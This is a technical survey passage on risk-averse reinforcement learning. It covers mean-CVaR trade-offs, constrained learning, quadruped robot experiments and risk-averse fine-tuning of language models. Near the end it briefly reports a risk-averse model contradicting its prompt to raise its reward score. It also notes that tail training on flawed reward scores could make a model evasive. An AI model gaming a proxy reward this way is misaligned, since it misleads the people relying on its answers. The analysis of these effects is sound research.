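Once the reward is settled, the owner of an agent still has to decide how much average return to give up for protection against bad outcomes. The amount given up is the best attainable average return minus the average return of the policy the agent follows. The delivery robot gives up 1 point by taking the long route, which averages 6, instead of the short route, which averages 7. This raises its CVaR at α = 0.1 from −20 to 6.

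### The frontier of mean and CVaR

We can plot each policy as a point with its mean and CVaR as coordinates. The frontier consists of the policies that no other policy beats on one of these numbers without doing worse on the other. The policies with the best mean and the best CVaR lie at its two ends. A policy's mean is never below its CVaR, so switching from the best-mean policy to the best-CVaR policy lowers the mean by at most the best mean minus the best CVaR. For the robot, this limit is 7 − 6 = 1, which is exactly how much its mean falls.

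An owner can choose a point in three ways:

- *Set α and maximise CVaR alone.* The robot takes the long route at any α below 0.75 and the short route above that.
- *Weight the mean against CVaR.* With weight w on CVaR at α = 0.1, the short route scores 7 − 27w and the long route 6. The robot takes the long route as soon as w exceeds 1/27, or about 4 percent.
- *Maximise the mean subject to a limit on CVaR.* The owner states the lowest acceptable CVaR, and the agent earns as much as it can within that limit.

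Maximising CVaR alone can lower average return unnecessarily, because CVaR doesn't count prizes outside the tail, such as the one on the lucky route. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) cites a lexicographic method that maximises CVaR first, then chooses the policy with the highest average return among those that tie.

### What a weighted sum can miss

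Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin before each trip to choose its route. It returns 6 on half of all trips, 10 on 47.5 percent and −50 on 2.5 percent. Its mean is 6.5, halfway between the two routes. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is

(0.025 × (−50) + 0.075 × 6) / 0.1 = −8,

which is lower than the halfway value of −7. The short route's own worst tenth includes some ordinary trips that return 10. In the mixture, trips that return 6 take their place, which lowers the average.

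Mixing two policies can never give a better CVaR than the weighted average of their separate CVaRs. For a fixed threshold y, Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression for CVaR is an ordinary average, so the mixture's score is the weighted average of the two policies' scores. CVaR is the score at the best y, and a mixture has to use the same y for both policies, even if each would score better with its own.

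A weighted sum therefore never selects the coin toss. At w = 1/27, both routes score 6 and the coin toss scores about 5.96. The short route scores highest at smaller weights, and the long route at larger ones. But an owner who can accept a CVaR no lower than −8 would prefer the coin toss, which has a mean of 6.5, to the long route, which has a mean of 6, and a CVaR limit of −8 would select the coin toss.

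The same gap can occur without randomising. Suppose a third route had a mean of 6.5 and a CVaR of −7.5. It would do better than the coin toss, but no weight would select it, because it also lies below the straight line between the other two routes. Someone who tries many weights and plots the results could therefore wrongly conclude that no policies exist between a risky one and a cautious one.

### Learning under a limit

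To maximise the mean while keeping CVaR at or above a limit c, the usual method maximises

E[G] + λ × (CVaR − c),

where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price of falling short of the limit. After each round of training, the learner updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (c − CVaR)),

with η as a small step size. The multiplier rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while the policy has room to spare. Yinlam Chow and co-authors developed an early version for reinforcement learning in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015).

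The learner has to adjust the policy, the threshold y and the multiplier together, although each depends on the others. *Risk-Aware Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cheng, 2026) describes updating them at three different speeds, so that the slower ones stay nearly constant while the faster ones adjust.

For a fixed λ, the objective is again a weighted sum, so it has the same weakness. Suppose the limit is −8. While λ is below 1/26, the robot takes the short route and misses the limit by 12, so λ rises. Once λ passes 1/26, the robot switches to the long route and beats the limit by 14, so λ falls again. In the long run, the robot takes the short route in about 54 percent of the rounds. The CVaRs of the individual rounds average −8, so the robot appears to meet the limit, but choosing the route at random in those proportions before every trip would give a CVaR of about −9.1, which breaks it.

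Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, deal with this by keeping the threshold y outside the weighted sum. Their method works for any optimized certainty equivalent, meaning any measure of the form max over y of y + E[u(X − y)], which includes CVaR. Once y is fixed, the objective and the limits are ordinary averages, and under mild conditions the multiplier method then has no duality gap.

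The right threshold for the robot is y = 6. With y fixed at that value, the short route scores −22, the long route 6, and the coin toss −8, halfway between them. The short route is now 14 below the limit and the long route 14 above it, so the robot divides its rounds equally between the two, and the mixture meets the limit.

Lee and colleagues prove that their method loses nothing if, for every threshold near the best one, some policy satisfies all the limits with room to spare. Finding the best threshold is still a non-convex search, so they prove convergence only to an approximately stationary point. At the end, their algorithm also draws one policy at random from those it found during training. If each round had found an exact best response, the robot would get the short route about half the time, and that route breaks the limit when used alone.

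Their measure also applies to single steps instead of whole trajectories. It describes the reward at a randomly chosen time step, with earlier steps more likely because of discounting. Suppose one agent loses 1 point at each of 100 steps, and another loses 10 points at a single step and nothing at the others. Without discounting, the per-step CVaR at α = 0.01 is −1 for the first agent and −10 for the second, although the first loses ten times as much in total. A per-step limit therefore suits hazards that cause immediate harm, such as excessive speed, but works poorly for losses that build up slowly.

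### Measured rewards and violations

Researchers usually test constrained methods on tasks with two signals, a reward to maximise and a cost that counts unsafe events. The constraint applies to the cost, so nobody has to decide how many points of reward to subtract for a collision.

Lee and colleagues used four navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks with safety rules. They compared their method, with PPO as its inner learner, against PPO without any limit. The figures are averages over the last ten evaluation episodes, and each step that breaks a rule adds 1 to the cost.

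| Task | Reward, PPO | Reward, CVaR limit | Cost, PPO | Cost, CVaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 24.29 | 2.58 | 150.76 | 0 |
| Circle | 60.18 | 39.19 | 206.74 | 0 |
| Goal | 21.89 | 13.56 | 45.09 | 0 |
| Push | 0.93 | 2.42 | 38.48 | 0 |

The limit eliminated all recorded violations but also cut reward by 89 percent in Button and by more than a third in Circle and Goal. Ten episodes without a violation are weak evidence about rare violations, since a policy that breaks a rule in a quarter of its episodes would still complete ten without a violation about 6 percent of the time.

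The table also can't show how much of the loss in average performance comes from limiting the worst outcomes specifically. PPO had no cost limit and broke the rules constantly, so even a limit on the average cost would have forced it to change its behaviour.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer comparison, because all three of the methods it tests build on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions. SAC-Lagrangian limits the average cost, while WCSAC and the paper's own method, ORAC, limit the CVaR of the cost. In the PointGoal1 and PointButton1 tasks, a simulated robot has to reach a target or press the right button without touching obstacles. In CityLearn, a controller has to keep a building comfortable, draw little electricity from the grid and cope with power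 cuts.

Each cell gives the average reward, the average cost and the CVaR of the cost. Here CVaR is the average of the highest costs, so lower is better.

| Task | Limit | SAC-Lagrangian | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, α = 0.25 | 10 | 35.1 / 15.5 / 31.0 | 32.1 / 3.9 / 10.6 | 32.8 / 3.9 / 10.0 |
| PointButton1, α = 0.25 | 10 | 14.6 / 19.7 / 36.1 | 10.1 / 4.7 / 11.4 | 11.2 / 4.7 / 12.7 |
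| CityLearn, α = 0.05 | 720 | −606 / 773 / 861 | −1418 / 623 / 700 | −1299 / 630 / 703 |

In PointGoal1, ORAC reduced the CVaR of the cost by two thirds, but its reward was about 7 percent lower. In PointButton1, where some obstacles move, its reward was 23 percent lower and it still did not meet the limit. Relaxing α to 0.5 reduced these losses to about 3 percent in PointGoal1 and about 5 percent in PointButton1. In CityLearn, the CVaR of the cost fell by 18 percent, but the penalty for drawing electricity more than doubled.

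These figures probably overstate how much average reward a learner gives up for tail protection. SAC-Lagrangian exceeded its limit on the average cost in all three tasks, so it earned some reward that it could not have earned within that limit. In CityLearn, both risk-averse methods also stayed well below the limit of 720, so they were more cautious than they had to be.

ORAC's advantage over WCSAC is less clear than its advantage over no protection. In PointButton1 at α = 0.25, McCarthy and colleagues call ORAC's reward significantly higher than WCSAC's, but the gap of 1.1 is small compared with the spread over ten seeds, and ORAC also had a higher CVaR of cost. ORAC therefore seems to be at a different point on the trade-off between reward and risk. *Conditional Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2026) continues this line of work.

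### When protection is free, cheap or expensive

*Studies of risk-averse learners often report no loss in average return, or even a gain.* In Push, the limited agent earned more than twice as much as PPO. Santara and colleagues reported better tails for RAIL without a worse mean. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, a bachelor's thesis that surveys six algorithms, concludes that they avoided risk "without notable decrease in return". But as in Moghimi and Ku's experiments, a higher mean than the risk-neutral learner's shows only that the risk-neutral learner hasn't found its optimum, so the comparison can't measure how much average return risk aversion sacrifices. The limit in Push may have helped by steering the agent away from unproductive behaviour, which is useful but different from trading average return for safety.

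*Protection against bad outcomes lowers average performance only slightly when a safe action is nearly as good as the risky one.* The robot's long route is such an action, and so is a slightly wider path around an obstacle. The cautious policies in Chow and colleagues' grid and Rajeswaran and colleagues' hopping task had only slightly lower average performance. In PointGoal1, too, the robot can usually steer around static obstacles without losing much time.

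*Protection against bad outcomes greatly reduces average performance when the agent can earn reward only by taking the risk.* In the betting game of Mead and colleagues, for example, the agent starts with 16 tokens and is offered six favourable bets. Suppose a win pays the amount staked, and the agent always stakes the same fraction of its tokens.

| Fraction staked | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
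| All | 268 | 0 |
| Three quarters | 149 | 5 |
| Half | 77 | 13 |
| A quarter | 37 | 17 |
| Nothing | 16 | 16 |

Betting a quarter instead of everything lowers the mean by 231 tokens and raises CVaR by 17. No algorithm can avoid most of this loss, because nearly all of the high mean comes from the 26 percent of games in which the agent wins all six bets. The same conflict is milder in CityLearn, where the controller can't prevent power cuts and can protect the building only by using and storing more electricity in advance.

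Percentage changes in reward can mislead, because adding a constant to every return changes the percentages but not the choice of policy. The absolute loss in mean return and the absolute gain in CVaR are safer to report, ideally in units such as tokens, minutes or kilowatt-hours.

### A real trade-off or a failure to learn?

Betting nothing, the last row of the betting table, has a lower mean and a lower CVaR than betting a quarter. The plain CVaR policy gradient ended up betting nothing in Mead and colleagues' experiment. Comparing that policy only with betting everything would suggest that safety requires giving up an average of 252 tokens, but betting a quarter is safer and gives up less.

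McCarthy and colleagues found the same kind of failure in a version of the Guarded Maze with a separate cost. The short path costs 2 if no guard is present and 20 if one is. The long path always costs 4, and the limit is 5. A guard is present in 15 percent of episodes, so the short path costs 4.7 on average, which a limit on average cost allows. At α = 0.05 its CVaR is 20, so a limit on CVaR requires the long path.

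WCSAC found the long path in 60 percent of its ten runs, but in 30 percent of runs when the guard was present in only 10 percent of episodes. McCarthy and colleagues report that the unsuccessful agents got stuck and took neither path to the goal. They think these agents explored the long path too little because they overestimated its cost. The agents missed the reward for reaching the goal and were no safer than they would have been on the long path.

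ORAC gives the agent a bolder policy for exploring than the one it is learning. It trains several networks to estimate the same values and treats disagreement between them as a sign of ignorance. Where they disagree, the exploring agent assumes a higher reward and a lower tail cost than the average estimate. This makes it optimistic about what it doesn't yet know, while the CVaR still accounts for chance in the environment. ORAC also puts less weight on cost when the estimated cost is below the limit and more when it is above. It found the long path in all ten runs with the more frequent guard and in eight of ten with the rarer one. It doesn't guarantee safety during training, so the drawbacks of this protection may include accidents that the final figures leave out.

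The constraint also makes learning harder. Kim, Cho and colleagues, in *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, explain that risk measures are nonlinear, which makes it difficult to guarantee that a constrained learner converges to the best policy. They propose a method with two nested optimisation problems and prove that it converges for problems small enough to store in a table. McCarthy and colleagues used the linear approximation from this work for their larger tasks, but in the maze it never found the solution under any conditions they tried. Jiang, Mai and colleagues, in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, note that methods relying on estimated costs can become too aggressive or too conservative. If the estimate is too high, the agent gives up reward for protection it doesn't need.

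Distinguishing a trade-off from a failure to learn requires the mean and CVaR of every policy, including the risk-neutral ones, from several seeds. If a policy is worse than another on both measures, its learner has failed. On small problems, dynamic programming can compute the best mean and the best CVaR exactly. On larger problems, the best means and CVaRs that any method has reached give only a provisional frontier, which may move with longer training.

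### What the benchmarks measure

Many test environments are risky only because researchers add noise to the reward in one region. This makes it easy to check whether an agent has learned to avoid risk, but the researchers' design choices also determine how much average reward the agent gives up by avoiding it.

In the InvertedPendulum task of Luo and Delage, an agent that balances the pole in the noisy region for all 300 steps averages 300 points, but its CVaR at α = 0.2 is only about 58. Moving slightly to the left raises the CVaR to 300 without lowering the average. The same behaviour therefore gives the best average and the best CVaR, so the task can show whether a method finds the safe region but not how it handles a trade-off. The 70-point bonus in Mead and colleagues' LunarLander does create a trade-off between the two, but the researchers chose how large to make it.

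In Ant and HalfCheetah, the two tasks that Luo and Delage left out, even the score for risk aversion is meaningless, because an agent that wanders near the start avoids the noise by accident. They say that designing environments with well-defined, practically relevant risk-averse goals is a research problem in its own right.

Noise doesn't always create rare disasters. Lee and colleagues added small random errors to every action because their simulator was otherwise deterministic. Unrestricted PPO then broke the rules dozens or hundreds of times per episode, so the main hazard in their navigation tasks was common, and avoiding it hardly required a measure of the tail. McCarthy and colleagues also adjusted their maze, adding a 1-point bonus in one corner to encourage exploration of the long, safe path. This makes the task easier than it would be without such a hint.

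CityLearn is closer to a useful benchmark. Building managers face power cuts in practice, the agent can't make them less likely, and preparing for them uses electricity that would otherwise be saved. However, the researchers fixed the chance of an outage at about 10 percent per time step, so the measured loss in average performance applies to that frequency and not to buildings in general.

### Who should choose the risk level?

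No theorem determines how much average return a better tail is worth. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes choosing α for a particular use as a nontrivial calibration problem that comes from CVaR itself rather than from any one algorithm. Engineers can work out which policies are available, but whoever is accountable for the losses should choose among them. People who may suffer those losses without sharing in the gains also have a claim to be heard.

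Few owners have a considered opinion about α, so it helps to translate it into something they can judge. If a route returns 10 except for a crash with probability p, and p is at most 0.1, a mean-CVaR objective with weight w on CVaR at α = 0.1 gives it the score

10 − 60p × (1 + 9w).

With a weight of w = 1/27 on CVaR, the robot acts as if a crash returned −70 instead of −50. This figure falls to −320 with equal weights on the mean and CVaR, and to −590 with CVaR alone. If the owner finds −320 absurd, equal weights are too cautious.

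A limit on CVaR is often easier to discuss than a weight because it is in the units of the outcome, such as "on the worst tenth of days, the average delay must not exceed an hour". Before settling on a limit, the owner still needs to see how much it lowers average performance. Training policies for several limits and showing the mean and CVaR of each would let the owner notice, for example, if the last small improvement in the worst outcomes halves average performance.

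Some methods avoid retraining for each setting by training one policy that accepts the setting as an input. *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* does this for cost limits, so the owner can change the limit after training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning* does the same for α, and suggests that future work could set α from people's behaviour or stated preferences. Behaviour alone, however, may not show whether people dislike risk or think a particular outcome is very bad.

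Other methods let the agent adjust its own risk level. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) describes navigation systems that become more cautious near obstacles or when the predicted tail looks uncertain. It objects that someone has to specify in advance how these signals set the risk level, and that the signals may miss dangers the robot can't observe. Its approach treats the weights on the quantiles as uncertain and plans for the worst weights in a set, which someone still has to choose. An agent that changes α along the way may also abandon earlier plans, so its behaviour need not maximise the CVaR of the whole return at any α.

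*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) trains walking policies at several levels of CVaR, then uses a bandit algorithm to choose among them after deployment. The algorithm tries the policies repeatedly and favours those that do well, using only the return of each episode as feedback. This is a reasonable way to find out how much robustness unfamiliar terrain requires, because a policy that keeps falling soon gets lower returns. But the method is poorly suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable, because a standard bandit maximises average return. It would learn to send the delivery robot down the short route, and more data would only reinforce that choice.

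## Do these methods scale to robots and language models?

Most of the experiments so far used tables of values or small simulated tasks, and RAIL's claim to scale is based on Humanoid, which is also a simulation. Moving to real robots or large language models requires more trajectories, extra network inputs and outputs, and more resources for tuning. It also makes estimates of the tail less stable.

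The number of trajectories needed grows at least in proportion to 1/α as failures become rarer, regardless of network size. A larger network also needs more compute for each trajectory, so the two effects multiply. A language model has to write 10,000 answers to a single prompt to get ten in the worst thousandth.

Extra inputs and outputs add little computation to a large network. The augmented state adds one input, and learning N quantiles adds N outputs. But capturing rare failures takes many quantiles, at least 5,000 for a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs.

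Tail estimates become less stable when a batch mixes many tasks. A batch of 1,000 trajectories spread over 100 tasks has 50 trajectories in its tail at α = 0.05, an average of half a trajectory per task. The whole tail may come from the hardest tasks, including some on which no policy could do well. This instability depends on how rare the tail outcomes are and how varied the tasks are, but a larger model can add to it by leaving memory for only a small batch.

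The compute needed for tuning grows mainly with model size, because each trial of a new α or schedule takes a full training run. Comparing the finished policies also takes more evaluation runs when bad outcomes are rare.

### Four-legged robots

Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023) trained a walking policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. They used PPO with a network that predicts quantiles of the return instead of its average. A risk measure turns the quantiles into a single value for each state.

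They mainly use the Wang measure, which weights the quantile at level p by

exp(−βz − β²/2),

where z is the p-quantile of a standard normal distribution. At β = 1.5, the 5th percentile counts about 3.8 times as much as in a plain average, and the median about a third as much. A negative β favours the best outcomes instead. Because the method applies the measure afresh in every state, it doesn't optimise a static measure of the whole return.

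The policy receives the risk parameter β as part of its command, along with the desired speed. Training samples a new β between −1.5 and 1.5 with each command, so an operator can change β while the robot is walking to make it take more or less risk.

Learning quantiles did not noticeably reduce performance. The method reached a return of 27.6 when it optimised the plain average, compared with 27.9 for PPO. The CVaR version did worst of the variants Schneider and colleagues tested, perhaps because it ignores part of the distribution, but they trained each variant with only one seed.

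On a simulated obstacle course, a robot using the risk-averse setting descended steep stairs safely on every attempt but did not try to climb a 55 cm barrier. With the risk-seeking setting, it usually got over the barrier but fell on the stairs in most attempts.

They then commanded the real robot to walk up two steps at 1.2 metres per second.

| Setting | 27 cm step: refused / failed / succeeded | 41 cm step: refused / failed / succeeded |
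|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 2 / 4 / 2 | 6 / 1 / 0 |
| Risk-neutral | 1 / 6 / 1 | 0 / 7 / 0 |
| Risk-seeking | 0 / 3 / 5 | 0 / 7 / 0 |

These counts follow from the published percentages, which imply eight attempts per setting at the lower step and seven at the higher one. The paper's text reverses the two numbers.

On the higher step, caution prevented failures because the robot usually did not attempt the climb. On the lower step, caution did not help: the risk-averse setting failed four times and the risk-seeking one three times. The simulated robot usually got over a 55 cm barrier, but the real robot never got over a 41 cm one. A policy's estimate of its own chances in a simulator can therefore be far too high for the real robot.

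*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Zeng and Dixit, 2025) trains policies for a smaller robot, the Unitree Go2. It uses PPO to maximise the average return subject to a limit on CVaR, with a multiplier to enforce the limit. Training took about 15 minutes on one workstation, with 2,048 simulated robots running in parallel.

That speed comes partly from not waiting for complete trajectories, which would waste time in a parallel simulator. The learner instead records a short stretch and adds the predicted average return after it, so the tail leaves out bad luck that comes later. The limit is a moving average of the current policy's VaR, which CVaR can't exceed, so once training settles, the policy will usually miss the limit and the multiplier should rise to its cap. The method then maximises roughly a fixed mean-CVaR objective.

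At α = 0.25, the method learned more slowly than PPO at first but ended with a similar average return. An earlier version without the shortcut and without limits on the size of the CVaR update was unstable.

Zeng and Dixit also tested the policies in eight changed simulations. In two of them, one with noisy velocity readings and one with delayed commands, the policy trained at α = 0.05 had nearly twice PPO's mean and CVaR. The "nearly twice" in the paper's abstract refers only to these two. The α = 0.25 policy did best with changed friction and with outdated observations, and PPO did best on a slope and with changed motor settings.

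On the real robot, the success rates were as follows.

| Ground | α = 0.05 | α = 0.25 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ramp | 55% | 70% | 30% |
| Turf with hidden cones | 85% | 60% | 55% |

Zeng and Dixit report 15 trials per policy on each surface, although most of these percentages are impossible with 15 trials and all of them would fit 20. Some risk aversion still appears to have helped on unfamiliar ground, but too much kept the robot from climbing the ramp in 30 percent of trials. Success on the turf meant staying upright while following commands for 80 seconds, which suits a policy that takes short steps.

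On flat ground and on the ramp, the bandit algorithm that chooses among these policies after deployment settled on the one with the highest reward within about two minutes. On the turf, it ruled out the α = 0.05 policy because its reward per second was lower, even though the robot fell least often with that policy.

*Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (2023) uses the distance between the upper and lower quartiles of the predicted return to decide when to switch policies. This distance can reveal rough terrain, where returns vary widely, but a 5 percent chance of a crash may not change it.

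### Trajectories and returns in language models

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that score well.

In this setting, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. One prompt x with its answer y is a trajectory. The reward model usually scores the complete answer, and the return is

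G(x, y) = r(x, y) − c × log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)),

where r is the score, π₀ is a reference model from before this stage, and c sets the penalty for drifting away from it.

Some of the earlier difficulties with CVaR disappear with language models. The state already contains the whole history, so the policy can depend on any part of it. Adding a token to the text is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the choice of prompt and the model's own sampling.

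These two sources of randomness lead to two objectives. One is the average of the worst fraction α of all answers, pooled across prompts. The other is the CVaR over many answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts.

Suppose there are ten equally common prompts. On nine of them, an answer scores 8 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. On the tenth, a hostile prompt, every answer scores 0.

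| Change to the model | CVaR over all answers, α = 0.1 | Average CVaR per prompt, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.8 |
| No more bad answers to the nine easy prompts | 0 | 7.2 |
| Answers to the hostile prompt score 1 | 1 | 1.9 |

Ranking all answers together directs training towards the hostile prompt, so a developer who worries about hostile users may prefer it. A developer who worries about rare bad answers to ordinary prompts needs the per-prompt objective, which mainly rewards removing them.

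### Training on the worst-scored answers

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) rank answers across prompts. At each update, they generate one answer to each prompt in a batch (128 prompts for their smaller model) and train on the answers with the lowest returns. As in CeSoR, they start with the full batch and gradually narrow to the worst fraction α, which is 0.4 for film reviews and 0.2 for Wikipedia comments. For film reviews, they use the target fraction only in the last ten of 194 updates.

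The method is only loosely a CVaR policy gradient. It passes the selected answers to PPO, which compares each action's outcome with a predicted value and then shifts the differences to average zero. As a result, some actions in the worst answers become more likely. Subtracting the VaR would prevent this. In practice, the method resembles ordinary training on difficult prompts.

Chaudhary and colleagues used GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). The models had to write positive continuations of IMDB film reviews, and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia comments (Jigsaw) and web text (RealToxicityPrompts). The table gives GPT-2's average score on the worst-scored prompts, with standard deviations over three seeds. Higher scores are better.

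| Task | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
| Jigsaw | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

The two toxicity results are clear, but the IMDB gap is less certain because results vary so much between seeds. With GPT-J on IMDB, the score on these prompts rose from −1.51 to −1.11 in a single run. All of these figures describe the worst prompts rather than the worst answers, so a prompt that draws one terrible answer in a thousand would barely affect them.

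Average reward rose under risk-averse training, from 1.01 to 1.24 for GPT-J on IMDB and from 4.29 to 4.58 for GPT-2 on RealToxicityPrompts, again with one seed each. Ordinary RLHF had not reached the highest average score. These scores leave out the penalty for drifting from the reference model, so the risk-averse models may have gained some reward by drifting further.

The models became slightly less fluent. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed set of texts, rose by 4 to 7 percent in Chaudhary and colleagues' comparisons of the two methods. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 on IMDB raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

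These experiments were much slower with a larger model. Runs with GPT-2 took under an hour on average on two of the three datasets, while one pass through the IMDB data with GPT-J took more than 24 hours. Chaudhary and colleagues had to stop after 70 percent of the data and cut the batch from 128 answers to 8, which leaves four answers to learn from at α = 0.4.

### One model for many risk levels

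*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Zixuan Liu and co-authors, September 2026) uses the per-prompt objective. Each update takes eight prompts and, for each one, draws a risk level and samples 32 answers. A small network predicts a separate threshold for each prompt and risk level, so a difficult prompt doesn't fill the tail. At α = 0.1, about three of the 32 answers to each prompt fall in the tail.

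The risk level also controls how the model combines five small sets of additional weights. On Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, these weights increase the parameter count by 1 percent and the training time by 8 percent. A version that changes only the output layer also adds few parameters, but it needs 23 GiB of memory instead of 13.

They sampled 64 answers to each prompt in a dataset of prompts about harmful behaviour and measured CVaR with a learned harm score, reversed so that higher scores mean safer answers.

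| Model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| Trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| A separate model for each α | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model nearly matched the separate ones at risk levels it had not trained on. But the model trained only at α = 0.1 came within 0.06 of the adjustable model in every column, a gap smaller than the spread between seeds. On this task, a developer could have trained that one cautious model instead, with no visible loss near the average.

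All the models in the table use Chaudhary and colleagues' method, except the adjustable one and the untrained one. Liu and co-authors describe the method's objective as a CVaR per prompt, but the algorithm ranks answers across prompts. The method still did well on the per-prompt measure, so the difference between the two objectives mattered little here.

Their IMDB results can't all be right. For the model trained at α = 0.9, they report an average score of 0.29 over the worst fifth of answers and 0.89 over the worst four fifths. The score is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. If the worst fifth average 0.29, the worst four fifths can average at most 0.82.

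Liu and co-authors found the same overall pattern with Pythia-2.8B, and their largest model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These experiments show that the computation is feasible for models with up to several billion parameters. They use α of 0.1 or more, so they provide little evidence about failures that occur once in 10,000 answers.

### Nested measures and human preferences

Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) adds a nested risk measure to this method. The paper gives as one reason that the best policy for a static risk measure may depend on the history. This objection to static measures is weaker for language models, which already receive the preceding text as input.

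A nested measure can also be extremely cautious for text. The next state is certain once the model has chosen a token, so the measure only has an effect if it covers the model's own choice of tokens. With CVaR at α = 0.1 applied to every token, the adversary could multiply the probability of a 100-token answer by as much as 10¹⁰⁰. A developer would need a much milder measure at each token to get moderate caution over the whole answer.

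*Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback* (2023) analyses how a learner can optimise nested CVaR from human comparisons. Its theory covers infinite sets of possible transition and reward functions, which tables cannot represent. It claims to be the first formal treatment of risk-sensitive RLHF.

However, comparisons may not provide enough information to estimate a nested risk measure. *RA-PbRL* (2024) constructs two policies with the same reward distribution, which people would therefore rate equally, but with different nested CVaRs. Nested CVaR depends on when the uncertainty resolves, and someone who judges only the final results has no reason to care about that.

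### Why reasoning models seek risk

Work on mathematical reasoning often optimises the best outcome instead of the worst. A model can write many solutions to a problem, and if a program can check them, one correct solution is enough. Wrong attempts only use up computing time. *SPS* (2026) describes pass@k, a common measure of this ability, as the expected maximum reward among k independent answers.

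In *RSPO*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) give an example of two policies with average rewards of 6 and 5. When each policy gives two answers and only the better one counts, the averages are 6 and 7.5. These figures fit a first policy that always scores 6 and a second that scores 0 or 10 with equal probability.

The expected maximum of k answers is a weighted average of the quantiles, with weight k × p^(k−1) at level p. The weights increase towards the best outcomes, the reverse of a spectral risk measure.

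Such an objective helps when correct answers are rare. If a model solves a problem with probability q, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. For k = 8, a small increase in q raises this probability by about 7.5 times that increase when q is 0.01, but hardly at all when q is 0.9. Training therefore concentrates on hard problems. CVaR would instead concentrate on easy problems, because at q = 0.01 the worst tenth of attempts all score 0 and provide no gradient.

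*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that pretrained models concentrate on a few kinds of answer and that risk-seeking training helps them explore others. It also notes that most methods for optimising pass@k stop learning from a prompt once the model answers it correctly often enough, which can limit how often a single attempt succeeds. The paper therefore proposes a risk-seeking objective that keeps a gradient on those prompts.

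Risk-seeking training is a poor fit when the model's first answer goes to a user, because the user sees the failures too. A developer could reasonably train a model to seek risk when searching for a proof and to avoid it when giving medical advice.

### Errors in the reward model

A tail objective trains on the answers with the lowest scores, and those scores may be wrong. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) distinguishes the learned "proxy reward" from the "gold reward", the true objective that people care about. The lowest proxy rewards can come from bad answers or from good ones that the reward model scored too low.

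Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are harmful. The reward model gives low scores to 9 of them and, by mistake, to about 20 (2 percent) of the harmless answers. Those mistakes make up about 2 percent of the data for a learner that uses the average over all the answers, but about two thirds of the data for a learner that trains only on the 29 lowest-scoring answers.

The problem gets worse as the model improves. If only one answer in 1,000 is harmful, about 3 percent of the 29 lowest-scoring answers are real failures. Training then mostly discourages harmless answers that resemble harmful ones, which could make the model evasive. Harmful answers that the reward model scores highly never enter the tail, so reducing α does not address them.

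The share of the average shortfall in the tail that comes from errors depends on how the errors are distributed. If true rewards and errors are independent and normal, with standard deviations 1 and s, this share is s²/(1 + s²) for any α, or a fifth when s = 0.5. If errors have a much heavier tail than the true rewards, their share approaches 100% as α shrinks.

An example from Chaudhary and colleagues shows how a low score can lead a risk-averse model to contradict its prompt. The prompt is a review that calls a film awful and its plot stupid. The model continues by calling the acting fantastic and promising to watch the film again and again. The score rises from −2.99 for the prompt to 0.69 for the continuation. The researchers did check that the model wasn't simply repeating positive words.

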